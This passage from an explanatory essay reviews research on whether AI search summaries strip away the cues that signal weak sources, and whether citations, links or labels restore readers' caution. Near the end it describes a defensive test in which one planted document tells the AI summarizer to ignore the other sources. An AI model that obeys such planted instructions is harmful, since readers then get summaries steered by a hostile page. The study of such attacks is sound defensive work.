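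Studies disagree on how much people discount text when told that AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment, learning that AI had written some advice made people think the source less competent, but did not change their view of the advice or their intention to use it.

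The length of the text may explain some of the disagreement. A policy message or a conversation gives readers arguments to judge, while a headline gives them little to judge except its source. Older research on source credibility similarly found that a reputable source helped a one-sentence claim more than it helped an argument. A search summary is often closer to a headline, so the finding that labels had no effect on longer messages may not apply to the vinegar tip. However, none of these studies was designed to test that difference.

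### How people can distrust a summary and still follow it

A reader can trust one source less than another and still believe both. Suppose the woman with leg cramps gives a health service's advice a likelihood ratio of 9 and an AI summary a ratio of 4. In a survey, she would truthfully say that she trusts the AI less, yet the summary would still raise her belief in the vinegar tip from 20% to 50%. If the software had only copied the forum, the warranted figure would be 27%, so she would be 23 points too confident. If it had filtered tips as well as in the first version of the example, 50% would be the warranted figure.

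Surveys of how much readers trust AI summaries can't settle whether those summaries turn untrusted content into trusted advice. If a summarizer checks nothing, readers are safe only if they trust its answers no more than they would trust an anonymous forum's.

People may also form a low opinion of an author and then judge the claims separately. Someone might think that an AI is a poor journalist, read its article, find nothing wrong and believe it. This fits the experiment in which people trusted AI-labelled news less but still found it accurate and fair. Judging claims this way is reasonable if the reader can recognize a mistake, but she may find nothing wrong with an unfamiliar health claim because she doesn't know enough about the subject.

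A third possibility is that people don't notice the influence. In the mock search experiment, moving a summary to the top of the page changed attitudes but did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the summary, so the better position did not work by making it seem more trustworthy. An early summary may set a starting point from which people adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If so, a warning not to trust AI would do little for a reader who already believes she is ignoring the summary.

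Credibility ratings can also rise without a change in behaviour. Retelling the sweetener texts made them more credible to readers but did not make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

### Advice from people who learned from a summary

So far, the claim has reached one reader. If she repeats it to a friend, he hears it from someone he knows, with no sign that it came from a forum or an AI.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied what people learn from summaries and pass on as advice. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (*PNAS Nexus*, October 2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned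 about the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice.

The second experiment, with 1,979 people, controlled the content, because people who choose their own searches may find different facts. Everyone typed one query and received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews, so that both groups saw the same company name.

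People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. People still felt they had learned less when the summaries included links.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to adopt it. The evaluators did not know how the writers had done their research, so prejudice against AI does not explain their ratings.

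If summaries make people less convincing when they pass on what they have read, a false claim that a summary has made seem trustworthy should still lose some force when a reader repeats it to friends. A woman who had read ten forum posts about vinegar could tell a vivid story about a man whose cramps vanished in two weeks, but if she had read only a one-line summary, she could say only that vinegar is supposed to help.

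This may not slow a claim much, because summaries reach so many people that even weak advice can add up. If, say, friends are a quarter less likely to adopt advice from someone who read a summary, the claim still spreads further if the summary increases the number of people who pass it on by more than a third. Readers can also forward the summary itself instead of writing their own advice.

The similarity of the advice could even make a false claim more convincing. If three friends all recommend vinegar, it sounds like three independent opinions, although all three may have read the same AI Overview. People would also be less willing to adopt advice that came from a summary, whether or not it was sound. The experiments on gardening and healthy living measured how persuasive the advice was, not whether people can tell when it is wrong.

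Another limit, Hedrih notes, is that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone with a real friend in pain might do more research after reading a summary.

### The experiment that would separate the two views

A direct test of laundering could use the same kind of claims as the memory test proposed earlier, attributed at random to an anonymous forum or a national health service. Participants would read the claim on the source's own page, in an AI summary that named the source in the same sentence, or in a summary that did not name it. Half of each group would immediately rate how likely the claim was to be true, and the other half would rate it a week later.

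The six conditions reduce to five. A summary that doesn't name its source is the same text whether the claim came from the forum or the health service, so the two groups who read it can be combined. The table shows roughly how strongly people would believe the claim under each view, immediately and a week later.

| What people read | Laundering view | Filtering view |
|---|---|---|
| Forum page | Low, then low | Medium, then medium |
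| Summary naming the forum | Medium, then medium | Low, then medium |
| Summary with no source | High, then high | Medium, then medium |
| Health service page | High, then high | High, then medium |
| Summary naming the health service | High, then high | High, then medium |

On the laundering view, readers of the forum page notice the warning signs and remember enough of them to stay doubtful. A summary replaces those signs with the product's name and confident prose, which partly outweigh the forum's name even when it appears. On the filtering view, many people would miss the signs on the forum page. They might notice the forum's name more easily in a plain sentence, and their wariness of AI would keep an unsourced summary from being very convincing. After a week, people would have forgotten most of the sources, and the groups' beliefs would be similar.

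The most important comparison is between the forum page and the summary with no source. If people believe the summary much more, hiding the forum has raised their belief. The health service groups would show how much less people believe a good claim when a summary hides where it came from. Judging by the persuasion experiments described earlier, there might well be a clear gap on the first day, with little of it left after a few weeks.

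Published studies contain parts of this design. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) is probably the closest. Its participants saw identical information as either an AI answer or traditional search results, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules, and were told whether AI had created it. But the study compared formats and did not vary whether the same claim came from a good or bad source. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people chose which of two AI answers was more trustworthy, with and without explanations such as where the information came from. The explanations helped them choose the better answer, although clarity and prior knowledge also affected their choices. Links would need a separate condition, since *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust.

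The sentence containing the claim would have to be identical in every condition of the experiment, or a difference in belief could come from the model's rewording instead of the missing source. A separate group could read the model's own version to measure the effect of rewording. A group that never saw the claim would provide a baseline for how plausible people found it to begin with. People using a realistic search page can also avoid the forum, so another group should be free to choose which results to open.

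The experiment would need about 4,800 people. Xu, Dash and colleagues calculated that they needed about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. This experiment would have twelve groups, because five reading conditions and a group that never saw the claim would each be tested at two times, with different people each time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about four times as many people. Dropout before the later test should be manageable. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which compared AI conversations with textbook reading as ways to correct misconceptions, no group lost more than 6.4% of its members by a follow-up ten days later.

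Randomly assigning readers to see or not see a claim's source would show whether hiding it changes their confidence in the claim, but not whether they are too confident. To test that, researchers could collect real claims from forums and health services, determine what share were true, and compare that share with readers' confidence.

Experiments would also need to let the summarizer reject claims, as a real product does. Suppose it blocks 95 of every 100 false forum claims, and readers' belief in each of the remaining five is 40 points higher than it would have been on the forum. Someone who read all 100 claims on the forum might still end up with more false beliefs than someone who read the summaries, even if she discounted every claim.

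## Whether citations and links make readers more careful

Most AI search products show links with their answers, so a company accused of hiding its sources can reply that readers need only click to see them. Google made a similar argument to the Munich court. By that argument, the woman with leg cramps is no worse off, because a link beside the sentence about vinegar leads to the forum.

A link can make a reader more careful only if she looks at it. Even if she doesn't, it can make the answer more convincing by suggesting that someone has already checked it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI. One, aged 17, said that a link makes it "seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said she probably wouldn't check the sources if she was in a rush.

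If the vinegar claim is false, readers who check the links will tend to believe it less, while those who only see the links may believe it more. In the audit of health overviews described earlier, overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest, which gives readers little reason to trust an answer more because it has links.

### Relevant and random citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers in at most three sentences each. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers that revealed a web address only when someone moved the mouse over them. Some people got relevant addresses, which the researchers found by searching Google for the finished answer. Others got addresses that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

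Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gains over no citations were small, at 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations, and five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one did.

The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, but its figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13. The paper reports no test of that gain. Its analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

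The gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is hard to explain. People moved the mouse over a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had one, and they couldn't tell whether it was relevant or random without doing so. For those answers alone to produce an average gap of 0.27 points, random citations would have had to lower trust in them by almost 3 points. But the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Some of the gap may be chance, and an unchecked random citation could raise trust nearly as much as a relevant one.

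People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but people may check when they already doubt an answer, as the researchers' theory predicts. The finding therefore doesn't show that checking made them more careful. Those who uncovered an irrelevant address did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less.

### Broken links and highlighted doubts

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral ran a much larger experiment for *Human Trust in AI Search*, with 4,927 American adults. Each person read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions. One group saw the plain text, while other groups saw the same text with one change. Everyone rated the answers' accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The table shows how each change affected the average rating and people's willingness to share the answer, both on 7-point scales.

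| Change to the AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting of doubtful passages | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Ratings from other users | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Presented as ordinary search, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Only the links and the highlighting had effects on trust that remained statistically significant under a stricter test. Both effects were small, but the links added about twice as much trust as the AI label seemed to remove, so a product that shows links may lose little trust from readers' wariness of AI.

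In three of the seven answers, chosen at random, the researchers also replaced one link with a broken one or one to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant. People spent longest on the first answer they read, but a bad link there made no significant difference either. This was a mild change, since the other links still worked and a reader who opened one of those would have noticed nothing wrong.

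One answer was already wrong without being sabotaged. When asked how governments can fight inflation, Google's AI had recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight *deflation*, and had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Readers could have spotted the mistake from the title alone, but adding the references significantly raised trust in the answer.

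Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree than on people with one, on people who worked outside technology than on those who worked in it, and on Democrats than on Republicans. Li and Aral also describe people with less AI experience as more vulnerable, but their results show no significant difference by how often people used AI.

The highlighting marked passages in orange if a search had found conflicting evidence or nothing relevant. In some answers, it also marked passages in green if a search had found similar content. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. The paper concludes that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no version had only green passages, so the experiment didn't test purely reassuring highlighting. The highlighting didn't make people read more closely. They spent about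 five seconds less on each highlighted answer and about six seconds more on each answer with references.

Effects on trust may also disappear when people get feedback. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that source icons and confidence labels slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but they made no difference once participants learned whether its answer was right. But someone who tries vinegar for leg cramps may never learn whether it worked, because cramps come and go on their own.

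### Fewer wrong answers with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with an answer and got a more encouraging result. They gave 308 Americans eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta and then gave their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants could open Theta's sources but not search elsewhere.

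Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both, and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

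Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. They also increased agreement with right answers. An AI Overview most resembles the last row, where Theta gave both an explanation and sources. The sources roughly cancelled the explanation's added persuasion, so people accepted a wrong answer about as often as when Theta gave neither.

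The table also shows how well a participant's agreement indicated that Theta was right. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, people were 0.94 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, which is slightly worse than guessing. When it also gave sources, the ratio was 1.04, slightly better than guessing. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, and people should do better on easier ones.

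When Theta was wrong, only 37.0% of people who opened a source gave the right answer, but that was more than the 24.2% of people who had sources and didn't open them, and the 19.5% of people who had no sources. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. The improvement among people who didn't open them is odd, because sources they never read could hardly have corrected them, but it is small enough that it could be chance.

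### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate Theta's answers, and the ratings show that the results conflict less than they appear to. On a 7-point scale, ratings of how well a wrong answer was justified rose from 2.81 to 3.90 when it had sources but no explanation. People also became more confident in their own answers. The links made wrong answers look better supported but also made people less likely to adopt them. From the ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that links increased misplaced trust.

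The tasks also differed, because participants in the Theta study had to choose an answer to questions with definite answers, while people in the two trust experiments only had to say what they thought of an answer. Theta's participants spent longer when links were available, especially if Theta was wrong. When it was wrong and gave no explanation, the average time rose from 0.89 minutes without links to 1.39 with them. Neither trust experiment varied whether the answers were true, so higher trust was not necessarily a mistake. It is worrying, though, that trust hardly depended on whether the links were any good.

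The quality of the sources probably matters most. Theta's links were all real, relevant and generally accurate, so a person who opened one could find the correct figure and see that Theta's answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links would presumably not help, and might make an answer look more trustworthy than it should.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a pilot study of a chatbot that gave both matching and irrelevant links. When people checked the source, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching link and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. They also checked 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% of the others. With only six participants, these percentages mean little by themselves, but the study still shows a limit of checking links. Half of the chatbot's answers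 were correct, and a correct answer can have an irrelevant link, so people who reject every answer with an irrelevant link will also reject some correct ones.

A laundered claim is different because its source supports it. If the woman opens the link beside the vinegar sentence, she finds the tip on the forum, just as the summary said. She can correct her belief only if she recognizes that the page itself is weak. None of these experiments tested that situation. Theta's sources could contradict its errors, and the bad links in the other studies were broken or irrelevant.

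### How often people open the links

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified AI answers some of the time, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the AI's sources.

Browsing records, however, show that people rarely open the cited links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the source of the click rates quoted earlier, reports that people opened a link cited in an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. It covered 68,879 unique Google searches in March 2025, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one, so many never checked elsewhere.

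The 1% could be slightly too low. Pew Research Center recorded only the first three links in each summary, and most summaries had at least three. It also collected the summaries in April by repeating searches people had made in March, so some links may have changed. Correcting for these problems is unlikely to raise the figure to 10%. People who read AI summaries might also search for different things from people who don't, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a 2026 analysis of the same data, still found a drop in clicks on ordinary results after adjusting for the person and the type of query.

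The survey and the browsing data can both be accurate. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say she sometimes checks, and someone can check an answer by running a second search without clicking a cited link.

People open links much more often in some other settings. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with 37,561 readers in which the Washington Post tested AI answers on its own website in late 2024. Each AI answer cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. When an AI answer was shown, the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article rose by 14 percentage points, and the share that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 points.

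| Setting | What people did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches with an AI summary | Opened a cited link | 1% of visits |
| Chatbot answers to people's own questions | Moved the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Searches on the Washington Post's website | Opened a cited article | About 14% of searches |
| Online experiment with Theta's answers | Opened a source | 26% of answers with sources |
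| Interviews in which people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud | Opened a source | 64% |

The last two rows come from Kim and colleagues, whose 16 interviewees had a researcher watching them. Nobody was watching in the online experiment, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The Post's readers had gone to a newspaper's website to read articles, so many of them probably clicked because they wanted to know more. Every link also led to the Post, so they had no weak source to discover. The Google figure is the best guide to how often people click a source after asking a quick question about leg cramps.

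### If one reader in a hundred opens the link

Suppose vinegar does nothing for cramps, but 10,000 people read a summary that says it helps and links to the forum. If 1% of them open the link, and all of those readers then reject the claim, the link has kept at most 100 people from being misled.

The real figure would probably be lower. In the Theta experiment, people who opened the sources for a wrong answer were about 13 percentage points more likely to get the question right than people who didn't. If opening the forum helped as much, it would correct about 13 of the 10,000.

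The link could also affect the 9,900 who don't open it. In the original example, the woman gave the summary a likelihood ratio of 9, which took her belief in the tip from 20% to 69%. Suppose that she would give a summary with links a ratio of 10. That figure is invented, but it represents a small effect, like those in the trust experiments. Her belief then rises to 71%. A reader who opens the link and judges the forum correctly ends up at 27% instead. The average belief across all readers is:

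(0.99 × 71.4%) + (0.01 × 27.3%) = 71.0%

Without the link, the figure would have been 69.2%. Adding the link made readers as a group slightly more wrong, even though it worked perfectly for everyone who used it.

With these numbers, the link does more good than harm once about 5% of readers open it. If only a third of those who open it recognize the forum as a weak source, the threshold rises to about 15%. Google's 1% is below both thresholds, and the Washington Post's 14% is between them.

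This calculation leaves out two benefits of links. The first is that a few people who check can help everyone else. After the pizza glue answer appeared, people traced it to an old forum post and publicized the error. Tracing a claim is much easier when the answer shows its source, and a correction that follows protects later readers who never open a link. This works best for errors that are funny or harm someone who can complain, while a dull error, such as a false claim about vinegar, might stay up for years.

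Click data also don't show what readers learn from a link without opening it. If the forum's name is visible beside the sentence, a reader may need only to glance at it.

### When a link restores the discount

A link can restore readers' usual caution about a weak source only if it shows them something they recognize as weak. A well-known forum's name beside the vinegar sentence might do this. An unfamiliar web address is less likely to, because the reader has no opinion of the site, and a bare number or a row of small icons shows only that sources exist. The citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues were bare numbers, so most participants got the reassurance of a citation without any information about the source.

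Products differ in how much they show of their sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* notes that a desktop browser displayed up to three of an overview's sources, while a phone might display none until the user tapped "Show more". *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and concluded that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations". Showing more detail doesn't necessarily make readers more careful. In *PaperTrail* (2026), showing the evidence for each claim lowered people's trust in the AI but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

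Readers also need a reason to open a link. Someone about to cancel a doctor's appointment has more reason than someone adding vinegar to a shopping list. The Theta experiment suggests that people slow down when they have to commit to an answer. Doubt may also help, as it seemed to in the pilot study when the chatbot said it wasn't sure. The woman with leg cramps has little reason to check, because the summary sounds certain and she has little to lose by trying vinegar.

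A link adds unearned credibility when it makes readers believe a claim more than the linked page justifies. The forum link does this to a reader who notices that there is a source but not which one. A reputable link can do more damage. Suppose the summary puts a hospital's link after the vinegar sentence, but the hospital's page never mentions vinegar and only advises people with frequent cramps to see a doctor. A reader who sees the link without opening it has a good reason to believe the tip, and the more closely she checks source names, the more it will mislead her. She would have to open the page to find the mistake. Google's overviews do sometimes make claims that their cited pages don't support.

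## Ways to show source quality inside a summary

Readers who don't open links learn about a source only from the summary. Some designers have tried adding information about sources to the summary, from an extra clause to a panel of evidence. Others try to remove bad sources before the model writes anything.

### Three wordings of one tip

The simplest change is to the sentence itself. Here is the vinegar tip in three versions, using an invented name for the forum:

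1. "Drinking a tablespoon of cider vinegar in warm water before bed helps prevent leg cramps at night."
2. "According to CrampTalk, drinking a tablespoon of cider vinegar in warm water before bed helps prevent leg cramps at night."
3. "One anonymous user of the CrampTalk forum says that vinegar before bed ended their leg cramps, though it could be coincidence. Another user got no relief. This search found no medical studies of the remedy."

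Without a source, the woman can judge the tip only by how far she trusts the product. Naming CrampTalk helps only if she knows what it is. Otherwise she might take it for a patients' charity, and "according to" might even make the tip sound researched.

The long version works for a reader who has never heard of the site. It restores the speaker, the doubt, the kind of document and the unhappy reply. She could end up near the 27% that the forum post justified, and she would know what information was missing if she wanted to ask a pharmacist.

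It takes 35 words instead of 17. A shorter version, "One anonymous forum user says vinegar stopped their leg cramps but that it could be coincidence", takes 16 words but leaves out the recipe. A page of such sentences would be tiring to read, so a product might use them only for weak sources.

Nobody appears to have tested these wordings against each other in an AI summary. In the nearest evidence, attaching an irrelevant layperson's name to short statements lowered belief in them by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. Models can probably produce these wordings, since those in the SMeL Test could pick out the better sources when asked separately. The main danger is wrong attribution, as when Meta AI credited a Russian fake to Le Point. Readers are much less likely to overlook a name in the sentence they are reading than a bad link.

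### Matching each claim to its evidence

*PaperTrail* describes an interface for researchers who question an AI about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper and lists its claims, each a single statement that someone could check. The software stores every claim with the sentences in the paper that most resemble it.
2. When a user asks something, one model writes an answer and another splits the answer into claims.
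3. A model picks the stored claims that bear on the question and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.

The paired claims appear on teal cards beside the answer. Relevant claims the answer omits appear on red cards, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

On the forum page, a red card could restore the reply about the sore stomach. But the vinegar tip would get a teal card because the forum does support it, and readers would get no warning that the source is bad. The interface repairs omissions and exposes unsupported statements, which matters most when the sources are good, as peer-reviewed papers usually are.

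The developers tested it on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with the new interface and one with ordinary source citations. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.22 with ordinary citations. The researchers also measured how much of the AI's text people kept, where 1 means they changed nothing. The scores, 0.75 and 0.73, were not significantly different.

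Lack of time probably explains much of this. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and a reply to a new question took around 90 seconds. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found the new interface significantly harder to use, and some complained that it was cluttered.

To replace a sentence about Mars that she distrusts, an editor has to find the right passage, understand it and write something better, and she gets no feedback on whether she improved the draft. Keeping the sentence is much easier. The developers also suggest that the interface made some people more trusting and others less, which could cancel out in the average.

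The measure counts changed words, so it may also have missed edits that added useful caution. An editor who replaced "proves" with "suggests" would have fixed an important error but barely changed the score. The study found that people changed about as much text with either interface, but it didn't measure whether the edited drafts were more accurate, so the evidence cards may still have helped.

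### Tracing a summary back to its source

Analysts who write reports for others often can't use a fact without knowing its source. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of software that finds the source passage for each sentence of a finished summary. The test used GPT-3.5 in 2023, so the error rates are old, but the kinds of error are still instructive.

The study compared two ways of finding a passage to support a summary. One used a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and the other used *embeddings*, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find the one closest in meaning. Analysts judged that the embedding method found better support, but it also produced more passages that contradicted the summary (10% compared with none when the software offered one sentence, and 10% compared with 7% when it offered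 three).

The team also compared two ways of writing the summary. In one, GPT-3.5 summarized the documents directly. In the other, an older program copied out the most important sentences and GPT-3.5 only paraphrased them. The paraphrased extracts were easier to trace in all three collections of documents. For news articles, the contradiction rate was 5.6% of judgements for the paraphrased extracts and 13.3% for the direct summaries. For posts and reports about disasters, it was 8.9% for both.

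This comparison somewhat favoured the extracts. For the news articles, the software had only about five extracted sentences to search and showed the analysts three of them, so it was very unlikely to miss a relevant sentence.

The contradictions had several causes:

- **The passage was about another time.** News changes, and an early report may conflict with an accurate summary of later ones.
- **The passage was about something similar.** A summary said that the soles of shoes were the ultimate insult in Arab countries. Lower-ranked passages gave that distinction to throwing a shoe at someone or hitting them with one.
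- **The source text was broken.** Cut-off social media posts and badly formatted text sometimes produced meaningless "sentences".
- **The summary was wrong.** One turned "likely" into "highly likely", and another made one of four alleged masterminds of an attack "the" mastermind.

Only the last of these is a fault in the summary, but a reader who sees a contradictory passage can't immediately tell which kind it is. People also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. For the cybersecurity reports, one analyst marked 16 contradictions, another marked 3 and a third marked none.

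Quoting the source would avoid most of this. It is less convenient, though, according to research by Worledge and colleagues that B and colleagues cite. As tools moved from quoting towards free rewriting, people found the results up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half and checking took up to three times as long.

### Scoring sources by how well they agree

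A summarizer could also drop unreliable pages before it writes. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a way to do this without knowing the right answer:

1. The software splits the retrieved pages at random into two groups, and a model summarizes each group.
2. A model breaks each summary into single claims.
3. Another step tests every page on the claims from the *other* group's summary, so that no author can choose the questions. A model records whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
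4. The software compares the page's positions with those of every other page and works out an average score.
5. It discards pages that score below 0.06, and the model writes the final summary from the rest.

Each comparison uses this formula:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

The subtraction is meant to catch pages that agree even though nobody checked the claims. Suppose two claims about leg cramps are true and two are false. Careful pages support the true claims and contradict the false ones. Others contradict all four, and a third kind supports the false claims and contradicts the true ones. The table averages over every possible pair of different claims, while the real system samples pairs.

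| Pages compared | Agree on the same claim | Agree on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful pages | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| A careful page and one that denies everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two pages that deny everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A careful page and a lying page | 0% | 67% | −0.67 |
| Two lying pages | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |

Two pages that deny every claim get no credit for agreeing, because each page's position on one claim also matches the other's position on any different claim. A simple majority vote would reward their agreement.

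Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough claims, an author can't do better than to check the facts and report them honestly. The proof assumes that the other pages are informative on average and that pages don't simply copy one another.

The main tests used seven generated documents for each of about 2,400 questions. Four were full and accurate, one was accurate but very short, one was deceptive, and one combined a false story with instructions telling the AI to ignore the other sources. Ordinary summaries gave the right answer to 25.1% of the questions in one collection and 15.6% in the other. Source scoring raised these figures to 72.3% and 77.1%, while keeping only claims with majority support raised them to about 38% in both.

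Most of the documents were right, yet ordinary summaries did very badly, so the planted instructions probably caused much of the damage. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing one hostile document, which a simpler defence might also have caught. On 43 questions with real web pages, to which the team also added planted instructions, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. In that test, the deceptive pages scored 0.047 on average, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages, at 0.049.

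The method also penalizes brevity. The short, accurate documents averaged 0.039 and 0.053 in the main tests, below the pass mark, because they took a position on few claims. A forum user who replied only "No good evidence for this" could fail for the same reason.

In another test, four of the eight documents contradicted every claim. The scoring gave those four almost nothing, as designed, and the summaries were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% under a majority rule. But the truthful documents scored only about 0.03. Jiang and colleagues had lowered the pass mark to 0.01 for this test, and a typical truthful document would have failed at the usual 0.06.

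Sources that coordinate on specific lies are a bigger problem. In the table, two pages that repeat the same lie get the same score as two careful pages. If there are four false pages and two careful ones, each false page agrees with three others and disagrees with two, so it averages (3 × 0.67 − 2 × 0.67) ÷ 5, or about 0.13. Each careful page averages −0.4. The system would discard both careful pages and write its summary from the false ones.

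Jiang and colleagues accept that their method gives no reason to favour a single source over ten that make the opposite claim. They suggest removing near-duplicates first and giving more weight to sources with good reputations. But an operator could make duplicates harder to spot by having an AI rewrite the same story in ten styles.

A false claim could also get through on a single page that is otherwise accurate. The method doesn't penalize a claim that other pages don't mention, and once a page passes, the model can use anything on it. For example, someone selling vinegar could copy nine accurate facts about cramps from a health service and add a false one about vinegar.

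Readers would not see this scoring, and the final summary has no new cue about source quality. The instructions for splitting a summary into claims even include removing any mention of sources, which makes sense for comparing claims. The scoring cost about seven cents per question at commercial prices, which would come to $70 million a day for a billion daily overviews. The researchers expect in-house models to be much cheaper and suggest running the method on only some searches.

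### Labels on sources

Credibility labels are meant to tell readers directly when to discount a source, but the best field test found little benefit. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) added credibility labels for news sources to people's social media feeds and search results. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, they found no average change in how much low-quality news people read. They could also rule out even small effects on belief in popular misinformation about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

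People in that study could still see site names, headlines and who had shared a story. A label might have a larger effect in a summary, where readers have fewer clues about the source, but this needs to be tested separately.

Labelling only some items can backfire. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment with labels on AI-generated images. People became less likely to believe false claims illustrated with labelled images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images. The ratings Xu and colleagues used covered only about 60% of the links in Google's overviews. If a product labelled only those links, some readers might assume the unlabelled ones were reliable.

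A label unrelated to a text's accuracy can make readers worse at judging what is true. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people correct and false science texts, with and without a notice that AI had produced them. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that the notice made the correct texts seem less credible and the false ones more credible.

Labels can also affect how carefully people read an argument. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Participants either saw no label or read that the author was a person, an AI, or one helped by the other. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI help.

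| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so the human labels raised ratings only for the bad arguments. People who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner. The labels hardly affected the ratings that three AI models gave the same comments.

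These labels described authorship rather than credibility, so the result suggests a risk with source-quality labels but doesn't test them directly. It also points to a difference between taking someone's word and following their reasoning. The woman can't check the vinegar tip by thinking about it, so she should care who said it. But when a page sets out an argument, its author's identity doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows, and a "trusted source" badge might make her less likely to notice when it doesn't. Hiding the source also has a drawback, because participants liked the unlabeled version least.

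### Disagreement between sources

*ConflictScore* (2026) cites research that retrieved contradictory evidence for a quarter of open questions, even when the question was unambiguous. It also cites work that found models often ignored such conflicts and answered too confidently.

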